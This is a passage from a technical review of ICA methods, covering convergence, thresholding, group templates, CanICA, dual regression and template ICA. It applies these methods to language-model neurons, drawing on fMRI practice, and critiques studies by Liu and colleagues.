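Researchers usually have to choose the number of components in advance, and raising it can split existing components as well as add new ones. In *Stable Meta-Networks, Noise, and Artifacts in the Human Connectome*, the brain's visual network split into central and peripheral parts at five components, a control network into left and right halves at eight, and the sensorimotor network into face and body regions at ten. None of these levels is the single correct one, since a network and its parts can both be real.

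The number of components also sets how many principal components the analyst keeps at the whitening stage, and therefore how much of the data is passed to ICA. If an analyst asks for one component in the 100-neuron example, and both sources have equal variance, PCA keeps only the direction in which the sources add together. Temporal ICA then cannot separate them, even though its assumption is correct. The resulting map has weights of 1, 2 and 1 on the three groups, and the earlier cut-off leaves a single module containing only the ten shared neurons.

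In the pruning paper, Liu and colleagues try from 10 to 512 components and suspect that their algorithm failed to converge with 512. They call the number of components their only adjustable setting, although their method also needs a threshold.

### Getting the search to converge

Convergence is the main practical problem Liu and Han set out to solve. They argue that ICA has a poor reputation in language-model research partly because earlier comparisons relied on standard software, which often fails to converge on language-model activations. Barez and colleagues repeat that explanation in their survey. Liu and Han attribute the failures to outlier tokens and to a few components that converge slowly or keep oscillating.

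After each update, FastICA usually checks how far each component's direction has moved, ignoring sign, and accepts the solution if the largest movement is below a limit. Liu and Han set the limit at 0.0001, which in the usual implementation means that no direction has turned by more than about 0.8 degrees. One oscillating component out of 768 is enough to make the whole layer fail this test.

Their procedure for each layer has three additions to the standard algorithm:

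1. Scale every token's activation vector to length 1, then centre, whiten and run FastICA with as many components as the layer has dimensions.
2. If the strict rule fails, accept the layer when the 95th percentile of the movements is below the limit. Keep the remaining components but mark them as unstable.
3. If that fails too, halve the number of components and start again, stopping at a minimum of 16.

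The table shows how many of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers passed, before any refitting with fewer components.

| Tokens | Raw, strict rule | Scaled, strict rule | Raw, 95% rule | Scaled, 95% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

With a million tokens, the number of accepted layers rose from 2 to 10, while the total number of iterations fell from 3,492 to 2,741. Two of the eight extra layers come from the 95% rule, which lowers the standard for acceptance without improving the fit. In a layer with 768 components, it allows up to 38 to be unstable.

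The benefit of scaling is uneven. At 100,000 tokens it added no layers, although it saved some iterations. The count for raw activations under the strict rule went from 2 to 7 and back to 2 as the sample grew, which suggests that chance plays a part.

Convergence is also weak evidence that the components are meaningful. ICA converged on nine layers with only 1,000 tokens, barely more than the 768 dimensions. With so few samples, ICA can find a direction that isolates almost any individual token, and that direction may be stable. Even when ICA converges, another sample could give different components.

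Refitting with half as many components works for some of the difficult layers but loses detail, because it discards the directions of lowest variance. A layer with 384 components is therefore not directly comparable with a neighbour that has 768, so Liu and Han treat the accepted number of components as a measure of how hard a layer is to fit.

### Turning weights into a set

*ICA Lens* stops at the signed weights. Studies that go on to extract modules choose a cut-off largely by convention. For example, *Mapping serotonergic dynamics using drug-modulated molecular connectivity in rats* thresholds its component maps at z > 1.96, labelled p ≤ 0.05. If a neuron map for GPT-2 were just Gaussian noise, about 230 of the 9,216 neurons would exceed that cut-off.

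The effect of a cut-off depends on the version of ICA. Spatial ICA scales every neuron map to a variance of 1, so a weight of 2 is two standard deviations in every map. Temporal ICA scales the token courses this way instead, and the maps differ in overall size. A single cut-off then produces large modules for strong components and small or empty ones for weak components. Standardising each map before applying the cut-off avoids this.

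None of the three papers by Liu and colleagues gives the value of its threshold. *FNF* mentions only a "conventional fixed cutoff". In the main study, ten modules in GPT-2 had between 15 and 72 neurons (0.2% to 0.8% of the total), while ten in ChatGLM3-6B had between 761 and 4,016 (0.7% to 3.5%). Without the threshold, a reader cannot tell whether the larger model has broader modules or whether the cut-off was more lenient for it.

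An analyst could also apply the threshold to a different set of weights. Liu and Han distinguish a writing map, which gives the change in each neuron when a component grows stronger, from a reading map, which gives the combination of neurons that measures the component's strength. In the earlier example with two neurons, the first source has the writing map (2, 1) and the reading map (2/3, −1/3), since its strength is s₁ = (2x₁ − x₂)/3. The second neuron's weight is negative in the reading map because it subtracts the second source's contribution. The neuron maps from which Liu and colleagues take their modules are writing maps.

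Converting the weights to a yes-or-no set discards their signs and the differences between strong and weak members. *FNF* then recalculates each module's activity as the plain average of its neurons. In the 100-neuron example, the second spatial module has ten neurons with positive weights and ten with negative ones, and the component's own token course is (s₁ − s₂)/2. Averaging the 20 neurons would instead give (s₁ + s₂)/2, which is the token course of the other component.

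Keeping only positive weights would prevent such mixing, but it would discard half of the pattern. The two directions of a component may belong together in brains but not always in language models. *Transient brain activity disentangles fMRI resting-state dynamics* found the same spatial patterns from the moments when regions switched on as from those when they switched off. In language models, the two sides of a component, which Liu and Han label separately, can respond to different kinds of text.

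A set of neurons can also fail to capture a function that a weighted combination of neurons captures well. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained small recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and tried to separate two unrelated ones, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and picking the stronger of two stimuli. They tested whether disabling one part of the network harmed only the first task and disabling another part harmed only the second. In networks with tanh activation functions, sets of neurons scored 0.00 on an index of this separation, and a search for better sets reached only 0.08. Allowing rotated combinations of neurons raised the score to 0.37, and allowing combinations that were not perpendicular raised it to 0.47. In networks with softplus activation functions, sets of neurons scored 0.59 without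 these combinations.

Saha and colleagues found these combinations by training on the tasks, so ICA, which uses no information about the tasks, might not find them. They also report that grammar and meaning occupy separable combinations of the same neurons in language models, but in that case they judged the separation by which sentences ended up close together and did not disable anything. Their results still show that a module can fail a test of function even when the network keeps two functions apart. An unthresholded neuron map describes a weighted combination of this kind, and the cut-off reduces it to a set of neurons.

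## How a template is computed from a group

A module computed from a single text may be mostly specific to that text, so researchers pool data from a group before running ICA to find patterns that recur. In brain imaging, the individuals in the group are people. In the main study, they are texts run through one model. If the group consists of different models, the data must be arranged differently.

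### Stacking the data and running ICA once

The standard method is group ICA by concatenation, which Vince Calhoun and co-workers introduced for fMRI in 2001. With texts as the individuals and spatial ICA as the version, it has four steps:

1. Reduce each text. PCA replaces the rows of its activation matrix with a smaller number of rows. Each new row is a pattern of weights across all the neurons.
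2. Stack the reduced matrices vertically.
3. Reduce the stack with a second PCA, keeping as many rows as there will be components.
4. Run ICA once. The resulting neuron maps are the templates.

For 100 texts of 300 tokens each, the full stack would have 30,000 rows. Keeping 50 patterns per text reduces it to 5,000, and the second PCA might reduce it to 10.

Temporal ICA cannot use the first step in this form, because its samples are the tokens, which must stay separate. Instead, the analyst stacks the complete matrices and runs one PCA to compress the columns. The main study matches this simpler version, since Liu and colleagues describe stacking the data and applying ICA to the result, without reducing each text separately.

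Both versions assume that a component has the same neuron map in every individual and that only its token course can differ. Cutting the token course at the boundaries between texts gives each text its own segment.

*Ultrafine brain intrinsic connectivity networks template via very-high-order independent component analysis* (Mirzaeian, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to fMRI scans of 57,709 people. Each scan had at least 120 time points, so stacking the scans without reducing them would have produced at least 6.9 million rows. The researchers instead reduced each person's data, stacked the results, reduced the stack, and extracted 500 components.

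Only 131 of the 500 components became templates. The researchers dropped components that were unstable when they reran the algorithm. They then split the people into random halves 50 times, ran ICA on each half, and kept only components whose matching maps had an average correlation of at least 0.80. They also removed components that lay outside the brain's grey matter or looked like known artefacts. Liu and colleagues describe no such selection in the main study, where all ten components became templates.

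### What stacking favours and hides

The PCA step keeps the directions with the most variance in the pooled data. For N texts, the pooled covariance matrix is

C = Σ_i (T_i/T) [C_i + (μ_i − μ)(μ_i − μ)ᵀ],

where text i has T_i of the T tokens, a covariance matrix C_i and mean activations μ_i, and μ is the mean over all tokens.

The factor T_i/T weights each text in proportion to its length. If 99 texts have 100 tokens each and one has 9,900, the long text counts as much as all the others together. Taking the same number of tokens from each text avoids this.

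PCA may discard patterns that occur in few texts before ICA starts, because it ranks patterns by their variance pooled across all texts. For example, if a pattern has a variance of 20 in one of 100 equally long texts and is absent from the rest, its pooled variance is 0.2. It therefore ranks below a pattern with a variance of 0.5 in every text.

But if the rare pattern survives, ICA finds it more easily than it would in the single text. A source like those in the earlier examples, active at one token in ten, has an excess kurtosis of 7. If the other 99 texts lack it, it is active at one pooled token in a thousand, and its excess kurtosis rises to 997. A template can therefore come almost entirely from one text. An analyst can check for this by calculating each text's share of the token course's variance.

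The second term in the brackets comes from differences between the texts' average activations. For example, if a quarter of the tokens are computer code, a neuron with a constant activation of 5 in code and 1 in other texts has a pooled variance of 3, although it never varies within a text. A template built from such neurons would only mark which texts are code. ICA on an individual text could not find a matching component, because it first subtracts that text's mean. Centring each text before stacking removes the problem, but Liu and colleagues describe only the centring inside FastICA, which subtracts the mean of whatever matrix it receives.

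Pooling can also produce a template that fits no individual. Suppose one pattern has weights of 1, 1 and 0 on three neurons in half of the texts, and another has weights of 1, 0 and 1 in the other half. If the analyst keeps only one component, its weights are in the ratio 2 : 1 : 1, and a low cut-off puts all three neurons in one module, although each pattern uses only two of them.

The main alternative is to run ICA on each individual separately and group similar maps afterwards. Long texts then have no extra influence, but grouping is difficult because a component in one text can correspond to two in another.

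### Canonical ICA

CanICA changes how the group's common directions are chosen. Varoquaux, Sadaghiani and colleagues (2010) introduced it in *A group model for stable multi-subject ICA on fMRI datasets* in order to separate noise within a person's scan from real differences between people. Their model has three levels:

Y_i = W_i P_i + E_i
P_i = Λ_i B + R_i
B = AS

Y_i is the data of individual i, P_i holds that individual's main patterns, and E_i is noise. B holds the patterns common to the group, and R_i is what is specific to the individual. S contains the maps of the group's components, as in spatial ICA. W_i, Λ_i and A are tables of weights.

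The procedure estimates one level after another:

1. Run PCA on each individual's data. Keep the leading patterns, rescale each to length 1, and treat the remainder as noise.
2. Stack the rescaled patterns and run a second PCA on the stack. This is a form of canonical correlation analysis, a technique for finding what several datasets have in common.
3. Keep the directions that recur across individuals more strongly than noise would. The threshold comes from repeating step 2 on resampled noise from step 1, and noise alone has less than a 5% chance of exceeding it.
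4. Run FastICA on the remaining directions.
5. Apply a cut-off to the absolute weights in each map.

The crucial difference from concatenation is the rescaling in step 1. Let v be a direction of length 1 in the space of neurons or voxels. Its score in the second PCA is

Σ_i ‖P_i v‖².

Because the patterns in P_i are perpendicular and have length 1, each term lies between 0 and 1. It equals 1 when the individual's retained patterns fully reproduce v, and 0 when v is perpendicular to all of them. Each individual therefore contributes at most 1, however strong the pattern is in its data. Without the rescaling, the terms would be amounts of variance, which have no upper limit.

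Take ten texts and two perpendicular patterns that both pass step 1. The first is weak but present everywhere, while the second is strong in one text:

| Pattern | Sum of squares in each text that has it | Score with concatenation | Score with CanICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| In all ten texts | 4 | 40 | 10 |
| In one text | 100 | 100 | 1 |

If only one component can be kept, concatenation keeps the pattern from the single text and CanICA keeps the common one. CanICA thus corrects for strength and length, but it is more likely to discard rare patterns, because even great strength in one text cannot make up for a pattern's absence from the rest of the group.

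Varoquaux and colleagues also defined a test of stability. They split the people into two halves, ran the whole method on each, and put the correlations between the two sets of maps in a matrix C. With d maps in the smaller set, they calculated

e = tr(CᵀC)/d and t = tr(C̃)/d.

C̃ contains the absolute correlations after pairing the most similar maps. The first score, e, measures whether the maps from the two halves span the same subspace, and t measures whether the individual maps agree. If each half yields two maps, and the second half's maps are the first half's rotated by 45 degrees, e is 1 but t is only 0.71.

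They compared methods on 12 people at rest and 12 people doing short tasks, such as viewing checkerboards or subtracting numbers. GIFT and MELODIC are fMRI software packages, and tensor ICA assumes that people share time courses as well as maps. The scores below are for maps without a cut-off.

| Method | Rest: e | Rest: t | Tasks: e | Tasks: t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor ICA (MELODIC) | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
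| Concatenation (GIFT) | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Concatenation (MELODIC) | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| CanICA without the canonical step | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| CanICA | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

CanICA produced the most reproducible maps in both experiments. Removing the canonical step roughly halved t in the resting data. But CanICA without that step also did worse there than the two established packages, so comparing the two versions exaggerates CanICA's advantage over ordinary practice. All the methods had to use the number of components chosen by CanICA, which may also have favoured it.

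When the researchers raised that number to 70, most of CanICA's lead in the resting data disappeared. It scored 0.50 on t against 0.47 for MELODIC's concatenation, and fell slightly behind on e. This makes sense because the rule for selecting directions matters less when more are kept, so it should matter a great deal in the main study, which kept ten.

A larger group helped, but it did not make up for omitting the canonical step. In the task data, increasing the group from 12 to 62 people raised t from 0.55 to 0.72 with the step and from 0.37 to 0.49 without it.

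Reproducible components are not necessarily meaningful. Of the 42 resting components from CanICA, the researchers judged 26 to be brain networks, compared with 11 without the canonical step. Many of the rest were probably artefacts such as head movement, which appear in everyone's scans. Similarly, a language model's extreme activations at the first token would recur in every text and so count as reproducible.

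### Did the language-model studies use the canonical step?

Two of the later papers by Liu and colleagues name CanICA as their method, but neither describes a canonical step. *FNF* describes CanICA as PCA followed by FastICA, and its equations whiten the stacked texts only once.

As written, the procedure in *FNF* is group ICA by concatenation, which whitens the stack rather than each text. *Multiset Canonical Correlation Analysis simply explained* (2018) shows that one standard form of the canonical analysis amounts to whitening each dataset with PCA, joining the results, and running another PCA. The only PCA in *FNF* ranks directions by their pooled variance and rescales them afterwards. In the example with ten texts, this PCA would have chosen the pattern from the single text before the rescaling.

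The software may have performed steps that the equations don't show. The developers of the original *CanICA* package no longer maintain it and refer users to nilearn, a Python library for brain imaging. Nilearn's version runs the canonical step by default, but users can turn it off.

The canonical step only works if the program receives the texts as separate individuals. If it receives one stacked matrix, there is only one individual, so every retained direction scores exactly 1 and the scores can't be used to choose between directions. The algorithm in *FNF* passes one concatenated matrix per model to CanICA. In the pruning paper, Liu and colleagues likewise describe combining the neurons' signals into a matrix and applying CanICA to it. If the code follows these descriptions, the canonical step either did not run or had nothing to compare.

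Nilearn also smooths its input over 6 millimetres by default. This is reasonable for brain images, where neighbouring voxels tend to have similar signals, but neighbouring columns of an activation matrix have no such relationship. When using Nilearn on a language model, it makes sense to turn smoothing off.

The pruning paper merges modules with a logical OR instead of building templates. For each layer, Liu and colleagues ran ICA on 80 batches of texts and counted a neuron as important if it belonged to any module in any batch. They chose this rule because a neuron's membership of a module can change with the texts. The rule suits pruning, where deleting a useful neuron is harmful, but it keeps the rare patterns that a template is meant to filter out.

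### The ten templates of the main study

Liu and colleagues used 100 texts of each kind for their templates, taken from the datasets AG News, WikiText-2 (encyclopedia articles), MathQA and CodeNet. They mentioned CanICA only as a possible improvement on FastICA.

The paper reports "obtaining 10 functional network templates", which could mean one set of ten from all 400 texts pooled, or four sets of ten, one from each dataset. Some of the wording suggests four sets, such as the comment that different types of input yield similar networks. The later experiments also appear to use a separate decomposition for each dataset.

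Their results suggest that they used a single set of templates for each model rather than a separate set for each dataset. Their tables list matches between templates and individual components, with ten numbered rows and a column for each dataset. In Qwen2.5-3B, the same two rows have the most matches for encyclopedia articles and mathematical problems, and both are among the top three for news. ICA returns components in arbitrary order, so if each dataset had its own templates, a row number would not identify the same template across datasets. If the order were random, the chance of this agreement would be about 1 in 700. A fixed random seed could make the orders of separate sets more alike, so the tables don't prove that there was only one set.

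What a template represents depends on whether the four datasets share one set of ten components or each have their own. If they share one set, it has to cover news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code, and a pattern found only in code competes with patterns found in all four. A template that matches texts of every kind would then be a candidate for a general module. If each dataset has its own set, showing that a module is general would require comparing templates across the sets.

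Under either reading, the chosen directions depend on how much variance each text contributes. Liu and colleagues do not give the lengths of the texts or describe any step to balance them. If the code samples were much longer than the news articles, a single set of templates would mostly describe how the model processes code.

### When the group consists of models

Stacking tokens works only if each column represents the same neuron in every matrix. This is true for closely related models, such as a model and a fine-tuned copy, as long as nobody has reordered the neurons, but not for models trained separately.

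Consider two models with three neurons each. In both, one source responds to numbers and another to negation. The sources are independent and have the same distribution, as in the earlier examples. The second model is a copy of the first with its neurons in reverse order:

| | Weight for numbers | Weight for negation |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1, neuron 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Model 1, neuron 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Model 1, neuron 3 | 0 | 2 |
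| Model 2, neuron 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Model 2, neuron 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Model 2, neuron 3 | 2 | 0 |

Stacking the tokens gives three columns, and temporal ICA returns two clean neuron maps, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2). Both are misleading, but the analyst couldn't tell this from the maps alone. The first is the map for numbers in model 1 and for negation in model 2, so its token course follows numbers in the first half of the stack and negation in the second.

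The solution is to run the same text through both models and place the matrices side by side. There is then one row per token and six columns, one for each neuron in either model. PCA finds the sum and difference of the two sources, and ICA rotates them by 45 degrees to recover the sources themselves. The component for numbers has the six weights

(2, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 2).

Splitting this list at the bar gives each model its own neuron map. The template is now the token course, which the models share, and the neuron maps are the individual versions. When the group consisted of texts, the template was the neuron map and the individual versions were the token courses.

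Larger models have more columns and can dominate the result, much as long texts do in a token stack. Reducing each model's data first helps prevent this. The function in *Source code for mvlearn.decomposition.grouppca* (Ablin and Richard) can first reduce each dataset with PCA. It then joins the datasets side by side, runs another PCA, and uses least squares to link the result back to each dataset.

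Whitening each model's data before joining them gives every model equal weight. This is the canonical step of CanICA with the roles of neurons and tokens exchanged. The solution is the leading eigenvectors of D⁻¹R, where R is the covariance matrix of all the neurons in all the models, and D is R with every covariance between different models set to zero.

Canonical correlation analysis can separate sources without ICA when some sources match more closely between two models than others do. In the example, both sources match perfectly, so their scores are equal and ICA is still needed to find the rotation.

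The rows must also match. Different models often split the same text into different tokens, so a row for "unhappy" in one model might correspond to rows for "un" and "happy" in another. One remedy is to average each model's activations over whole words, which loses any detail within a word.

A single token course for all models is also a strict assumption, and two other methods relax it. Multi-view ICA assumes that the activations of model i follow

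x_i = A_i(s + n_i),

where s contains the shared sources and n_i is the model's own deviation from them. It estimates the shared sources and all the mixing matrices A_i together, which avoids choosing a common subspace by variance and only then looking for independence.

Independent vector analysis gives each model its own version of every source. It looks for components whose versions depend on one another across models but are independent of the other components. It therefore matches components during the calculation, whereas separate ICA runs require matching afterwards. However, Mirzaeian and colleagues considered a common variant less practical for large datasets than fitting templates to each person.

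No published study appears to have applied multi-view ICA or independent vector analysis to a set of neural networks, or computed ICA templates from the pooled activations of many language models. Even *FNF* (Liu et al.) decomposed each model separately.

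## How individual versions of a template are obtained

A template describes a group, so an analyst who wants to study one member needs that member's own version of it. The analyst can either run ICA on the individual's data alone and look for a component that resembles the template, or start from the template and adjust it to the individual's data. In the main study, the group is a set of texts run through one model, and Liu and colleagues ran ICA on each text alone. Brain researchers more often adjust the template to each person's data.

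### Separate analyses and the matching problem

Components from separate analyses are hard to match, because ICA can reach different solutions and can split a pattern in one analysis that it leaves whole in another. Pendse, Borsook and Becerra (2011), in *A simple and objective method for reproducible resting state network (RSN) detection*, also attribute the difficulty to noise and an excessive number of components. Mejia, Nebel and colleagues (2019), in *Template Independent Component Analysis*, call matching across analyses "highly problematic". Varoquaux and colleagues say that directly comparing components from separate analyses of different people is not meaningful, because each analysis estimates a mixing model specific to its own data.

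That objection is too strict for the main study, where an unguided match is informative. It is stronger when there is no match, because the text may lack the pattern or ICA may have divided it differently.

Fitting the templates to an individual avoids the need to match components afterwards, because each fitted version corresponds to a known template. The methods differ in how they use the templates and in what they assume about the individual.

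### Back-reconstruction

Back-reconstruction reuses the calculation that produced the templates. In group ICA by concatenation, the templates are a weighted sum of the patterns that remain after the first PCA,

S = Σ_i B_i Y_i,

where Y_i holds the patterns kept from text i, and B_i holds the weights they received in the later steps. In one form of back-reconstruction, a text's own term, B_i Y_i, is its version of the templates.

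This takes almost no extra computation, but it assumes that the first PCA kept everything that makes the text distinctive. Beckmann and Mackay, in *Group comparison of resting-state FMRI data using multi-subject ICA and dual regression*, warn that this makes comparisons between groups of people depend on the first PCA, which can create false differences or hide real ones. If PCA keeps only one pattern from a text, that text's versions of all ten templates have the same neuron map apart from scale, however different the templates are.

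Back-reconstruction also works only for members of the original group. The 100 texts that served as individuals in the main study were not in that group, so they have no B_i.

Some researchers use the name more broadly, for any step from a group result to an individual one. For example, *Parallel multilink group joint ICA (pmg-jICA)*, which combines scans of brain structure and function, applies the name to dual regression.

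### Dual regression

Dual regression needs only the templates and the individual's data, so it also works for texts outside the group. Let X be the activation matrix of one text, with T rows for tokens and n columns for neurons, and let S be a table with one template neuron map in each of its m rows. The first regression keeps the maps fixed and estimates how strong each one is at each token:

M = XSᵀ(SSᵀ)⁻¹.

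The columns of M are the text's token courses. The second regression keeps these fixed and estimates the weights that best reproduce each neuron's activations:

S_i = (MᵀM)⁻¹MᵀX.

Row k of S_i is the text's version of template k.

The factor (SSᵀ)⁻¹ separates templates that overlap. Suppose two templates have weights (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). If only the second is active at a token, with activations of (0, 1, 1), regressing on both templates correctly gives strengths of 0 and 1. Regressing on the first template alone gives it a strength of 0.5, because the middle neuron belongs to both. Nickerson, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Using Dual Regression to Investigate Network Shape and Amplitude*, therefore enter the full set of templates together and apply no cut-off to the weights. They note that the templates can come from any source, including an independent group or an atlas, so neuron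 maps from temporal ICA would work as well as those from spatial ICA.

The method assumes that the individual's map is close enough to the template for the first regression to find the right token course. To see what can happen otherwise, suppose a single template has the weights (1, 1, 0, 0), but neurons 1 and 3 are active together in the text, so the true map is (1, 0, 1, 0). If the token course is (1, −1), the activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) at the first token and (−1, 0, −1, 0) at the second.

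1. In the first regression, XSᵀ is the column (1, −1) and SSᵀ is 2, so M is (0.5, −0.5).
2. In the second, MᵀX is (1, 0, 1, 0) and MᵀM is 0.5, so S_i is (2, 0, 2, 0).

The template's module contains neurons 1 and 2, and the fitted module contains neurons 1 and 3. The fitted module keeps the template's label even though the two share only one of three neurons (an IoU of 1/3). *ICA-based Resting-State Networks Obtained on Large Autism fMRI Dataset ABIDE* (2024) describes dual regression as capturing individual variability while preserving the spatial characteristics of the group components, but this example shows that the equations do not guarantee that preservation.

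The weights were twice as large as the true ones because the first regression halved the token course. Nickerson and colleagues recommend dividing each token course by its standard deviation before the second regression. In the example, this restores the token course to (1, −1) and gives the correct map, (1, 0, 1, 0).

Standardising also matters when analysts compare individuals. If a component is twice as strong in one text as in another, the first regression doubles the token course, but the map stays the same unless it is computed with standardising, in which case it also doubles.

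A different error occurs when only part of a module changes. Suppose the template is (1, 1) and the second neuron responds twice as strongly as usual in one text, while the first is unchanged. The unstandardised version is (0.67, 1.33), in which the first neuron wrongly appears to have weakened. The standardised version is (1, 2).

Standardised maps combine differences in shape with differences in strength, which makes either harder to detect. They are also sensitive to spikes, which in brain scans come from sudden head movements. In language models, extreme activations at a few tokens would have a similar effect.

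### Why a fitted version is not evidence

Like the guided search in NeuroMark, dual regression returns a version of every template, even when the individual has nothing like it. If the text's map in the example above were (0.1, 0, 1, 1), neuron 1 would follow neurons 3 and 4 only faintly. The first regression would take its token course from that faint signal, and the second would return (2, 0, 20, 20). With a cut-off at half the largest weight, the fitted module would contain neurons 3 and 4, neither of which is in the template. The calculation fails only if the first regression gives a strength of exactly zero at every token, which is very unlikely with real activations.

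Even a close resemblance to the template can be misleading, because dual regression can produce one from pure noise. Suppose a template weights 50 of GPT-2's 9,216 neurons at 1 and the rest at 0, and every neuron's activation is independent noise with variance 1. The first regression averages the 50 neurons at each token. Each of the 50 correlates slightly with this average because it contributes to it, while the other neurons correlate with it only by chance. The second regression therefore gives weights of about 1 inside the template's module and 0 outside it, with a random error of roughly √(50/T), where T is the number of tokens. The table shows the expected correlation between the fitted version and the template.

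| Tokens of noise | Correlation with the template |
|---|---|
| 300 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 |
| 100,000 | 0.96 |

More data makes the problem worse because it reduces the random error but leaves the template unchanged. Standardising the token course leaves these correlations the same but shows how weak the pattern is. The weights inside the module fall to about 0.14, whereas they would be near 1 if the neurons closely followed a common signal.

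One check is to shuffle each neuron's activations separately across the tokens, which destroys any coordination between neurons, and repeat the fit. If the result resembles the template just as closely, the original resemblance is no evidence that the text contains the template.

### Spatially constrained ICA

Both steps of dual regression use least squares, which does not force an individual's maps to be independent of one another. Spatially constrained ICA, the method behind NeuroMark, requires the maps to be independent as well as similar to the templates.

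*High-Order Triadic Functional Connectivity in the Brain and Beyond* (2026) applies a version called MOO-ICAR to scans of 600 people, using 105 templates derived from more than 20 studies. The templates come from group analyses that used eight different numbers of components, from 25 to 200, so they include both large networks and smaller parts.

MOO-ICAR has one objective for independence and another for similarity. A simple way to combine them is to look for the map y with the highest value of

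a·J(y) + (1 − a)·F(y),

where J measures how far y is from Gaussian, F is its correlation with the template, and the analyst chooses a between 0 and 1.

The effect of a is easy to calculate when a text has two independent neuron maps with equal kurtosis. Suppose the template lies between them in the whitened space, 30 degrees from the first. Let J be the kurtosis divided by its maximum, so that both scores have a maximum of 1. At an angle θ from the first map, J = cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ and F = cos(30° − θ). A search that starts at the template ends at these angles:

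| Weight on independence (a) | Distance from the text's own map | Distance from the template |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 30° |
| 0.5 | 6° | 24° |
| 0.1 | 24° | 6° |
| 0 | 30° | 0° |

Equal weights give a result much closer to the text's own map, while weighting similarity heavily mostly returns the template. Mejia and colleagues criticise a related method because the analyst has to tune this trade-off instead of deriving it from the amount of noise and individual variation in the data. The search also assumes that the individual has a map near each template. If no such map exists, it still returns the best compromise it can find.

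### Template ICA

Template ICA, which Mejia and colleagues developed for brain scans, sets the trade-off statistically. Its templates contain the mean weight across the population, s₀, and the variance of that weight between individuals, ν², at each location. The method allows larger departures from the mean where people differ more, and it assumes that these departures follow a Gaussian distribution.

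Suppose an individual's data give a raw estimate r of the weight at one location, with a noise variance of σ². The best estimate is then

ŝ = s₀ + [ν²/(ν² + σ²)](r − s₀).

With a template mean of 2, a between-individual variance of 1, a noise variance of 3 and a raw estimate of 6, this gives

2 + [1/(1 + 3)] × (6 − 2) = 3.

The estimate moves only a quarter of the way from the template to the raw value. If nine times as much data reduced the noise variance to 1/3 and the raw value stayed the same, the estimate would be 5. With a noise variance of 99, it would be 2.04. An individual with very noisy data therefore gets a version close to the template, whatever the data contain.

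To estimate the two variances, the researchers divide each person's data into two sessions and run dual regression on both. The noise variance is half the variance of the differences between sessions, and subtracting it from the total variance gives the between-individual variance. For example, if the total is 4 and the differences have a variance of 6, the noise variance is 3 and the between-individual variance is 1. If a text is split the same way, its two halves usually differ in content, so real changes in a module would count as noise and pull the versions too strongly towards the template.

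The model also includes extra components found in only one individual, which mostly represent structured noise. Estimating them together with the templates is impractical because with 15 extra components, each in one of three possible states, the exact algorithm would have to consider more than 14 million combinations at every location. The fast version finds the extra components with ordinary ICA and subtracts them before it fits the templates.

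Mejia and colleagues first compared template ICA with dual regression on simulated scans, where they knew the true maps. In the simplest case, with three components, template ICA had a smaller error after 200 time points than dual regression had after 1,600. Its maps correlated above 0.95 with the true maps for every simulated person, even with the shortest scans. In a harder test with six templates and three extra components, template ICA's correlations were nearly always above 0.95, while those of dual regression were typically between 0.65 and 0.90.

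The researchers generated some of these data with the model that template ICA assumes, which gives the method an advantage. But they got similar results in a second set of three-component simulations, in which they varied the position, size and strength of the active regions. Templates estimated from 100 people, each with two sessions of 400 time points, worked almost as well as the true templates.

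Real scans have no true maps to compare with, so the researchers measured reliability instead. They built 16 templates from 461 people and tested them on 20 others, each scanned on two visits. Reliability was the variance between people divided by the total variance, which includes differences between visits. With 15-minute scans, template ICA was 75% to 259% more reliable than dual regression, depending on the component. For 15 of the 16 components, switching from dual regression to template ICA with five-minute scans improved reliability more than doubling the scan length did.

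Making everyone's maps more alike does not automatically produce this gain. If the method pulled every person's estimate at one location towards the mean by the same proportion, the variances between people and between visits would shrink by the same factor, leaving the ratio unchanged. But the reported figures add up variances over many locations before dividing, so shrinking estimates most at the noisiest locations can raise the figures without making any single location more reliable.

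Template ICA assumes that departures from the template are independent across locations, which is unrealistic for brain maps because they are smooth. *Package ‘templateICAr’* (2025) includes both the original model and a later spatial version. Neurons in a language model have no comparable spatial neighbours, so the original may suit them better, although neurons in the same module could still depart from a template together.

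### Components that only some individuals have

All of these methods produce a version of every template for every individual. In *Preserving subject variability in group fMRI analysis*, Michael, Anderson and colleagues (2014) tested what happens when individuals differ too much for each to have a version of every template. They simulated groups of five people with six components and of 20 people with 15 components. They compared group ICA followed by dual regression with independent vector analysis, which needs no separate fitting step.

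Group ICA and independent vector analysis both worked well when the maps differed little or only one map varied. When several maps varied more strongly, group ICA returned composites of different maps. It also made errors in the time courses when one person had a component that nobody else had, or lacked one that the others shared. Independent vector analysis remained accurate in these cases. All the data were simulated as sums of maps multiplied by time courses, as both methods assume, so the comparison provides little evidence of how they perform on data that violate that assumption.

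Other models include a separate place for components that belong to one individual. In the form that *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) describes, the activations of individual i are, leaving noise aside,

x_i = A_i [s; z_i],

where s contains the shared sources and z_i those found only in that individual. *Shared Independent Component Analysis for Multi-Subject Neuroimaging* (2021) likewise extracts both shared and individual components.

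*Group Linear non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Applications to Neuroimaging* (2021) similarly separates shared brain maps, which are identical in everyone, from components that contain individual departures from them. In the dual regression example, such a method would ideally assign neuron 1 to the shared component and neuron 3 to a component specific to that text, rather than presenting the two together as a version of the template.

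A component can also be shared by only a subgroup of individuals. In the main study, this could be a pattern that appears in computer code but not in news or encyclopedia articles. *Common Subspace Identification*, a software package from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, searches the results of independent vector analysis for such components. It sorts components into those that correlate highly across all individuals, those that correlate highly only within subgroups, and those with no clear pattern, then identifies the members of each subgroup. CoLiG-ICA, a method from August 2026, also separates shared, subgroup and individual components.

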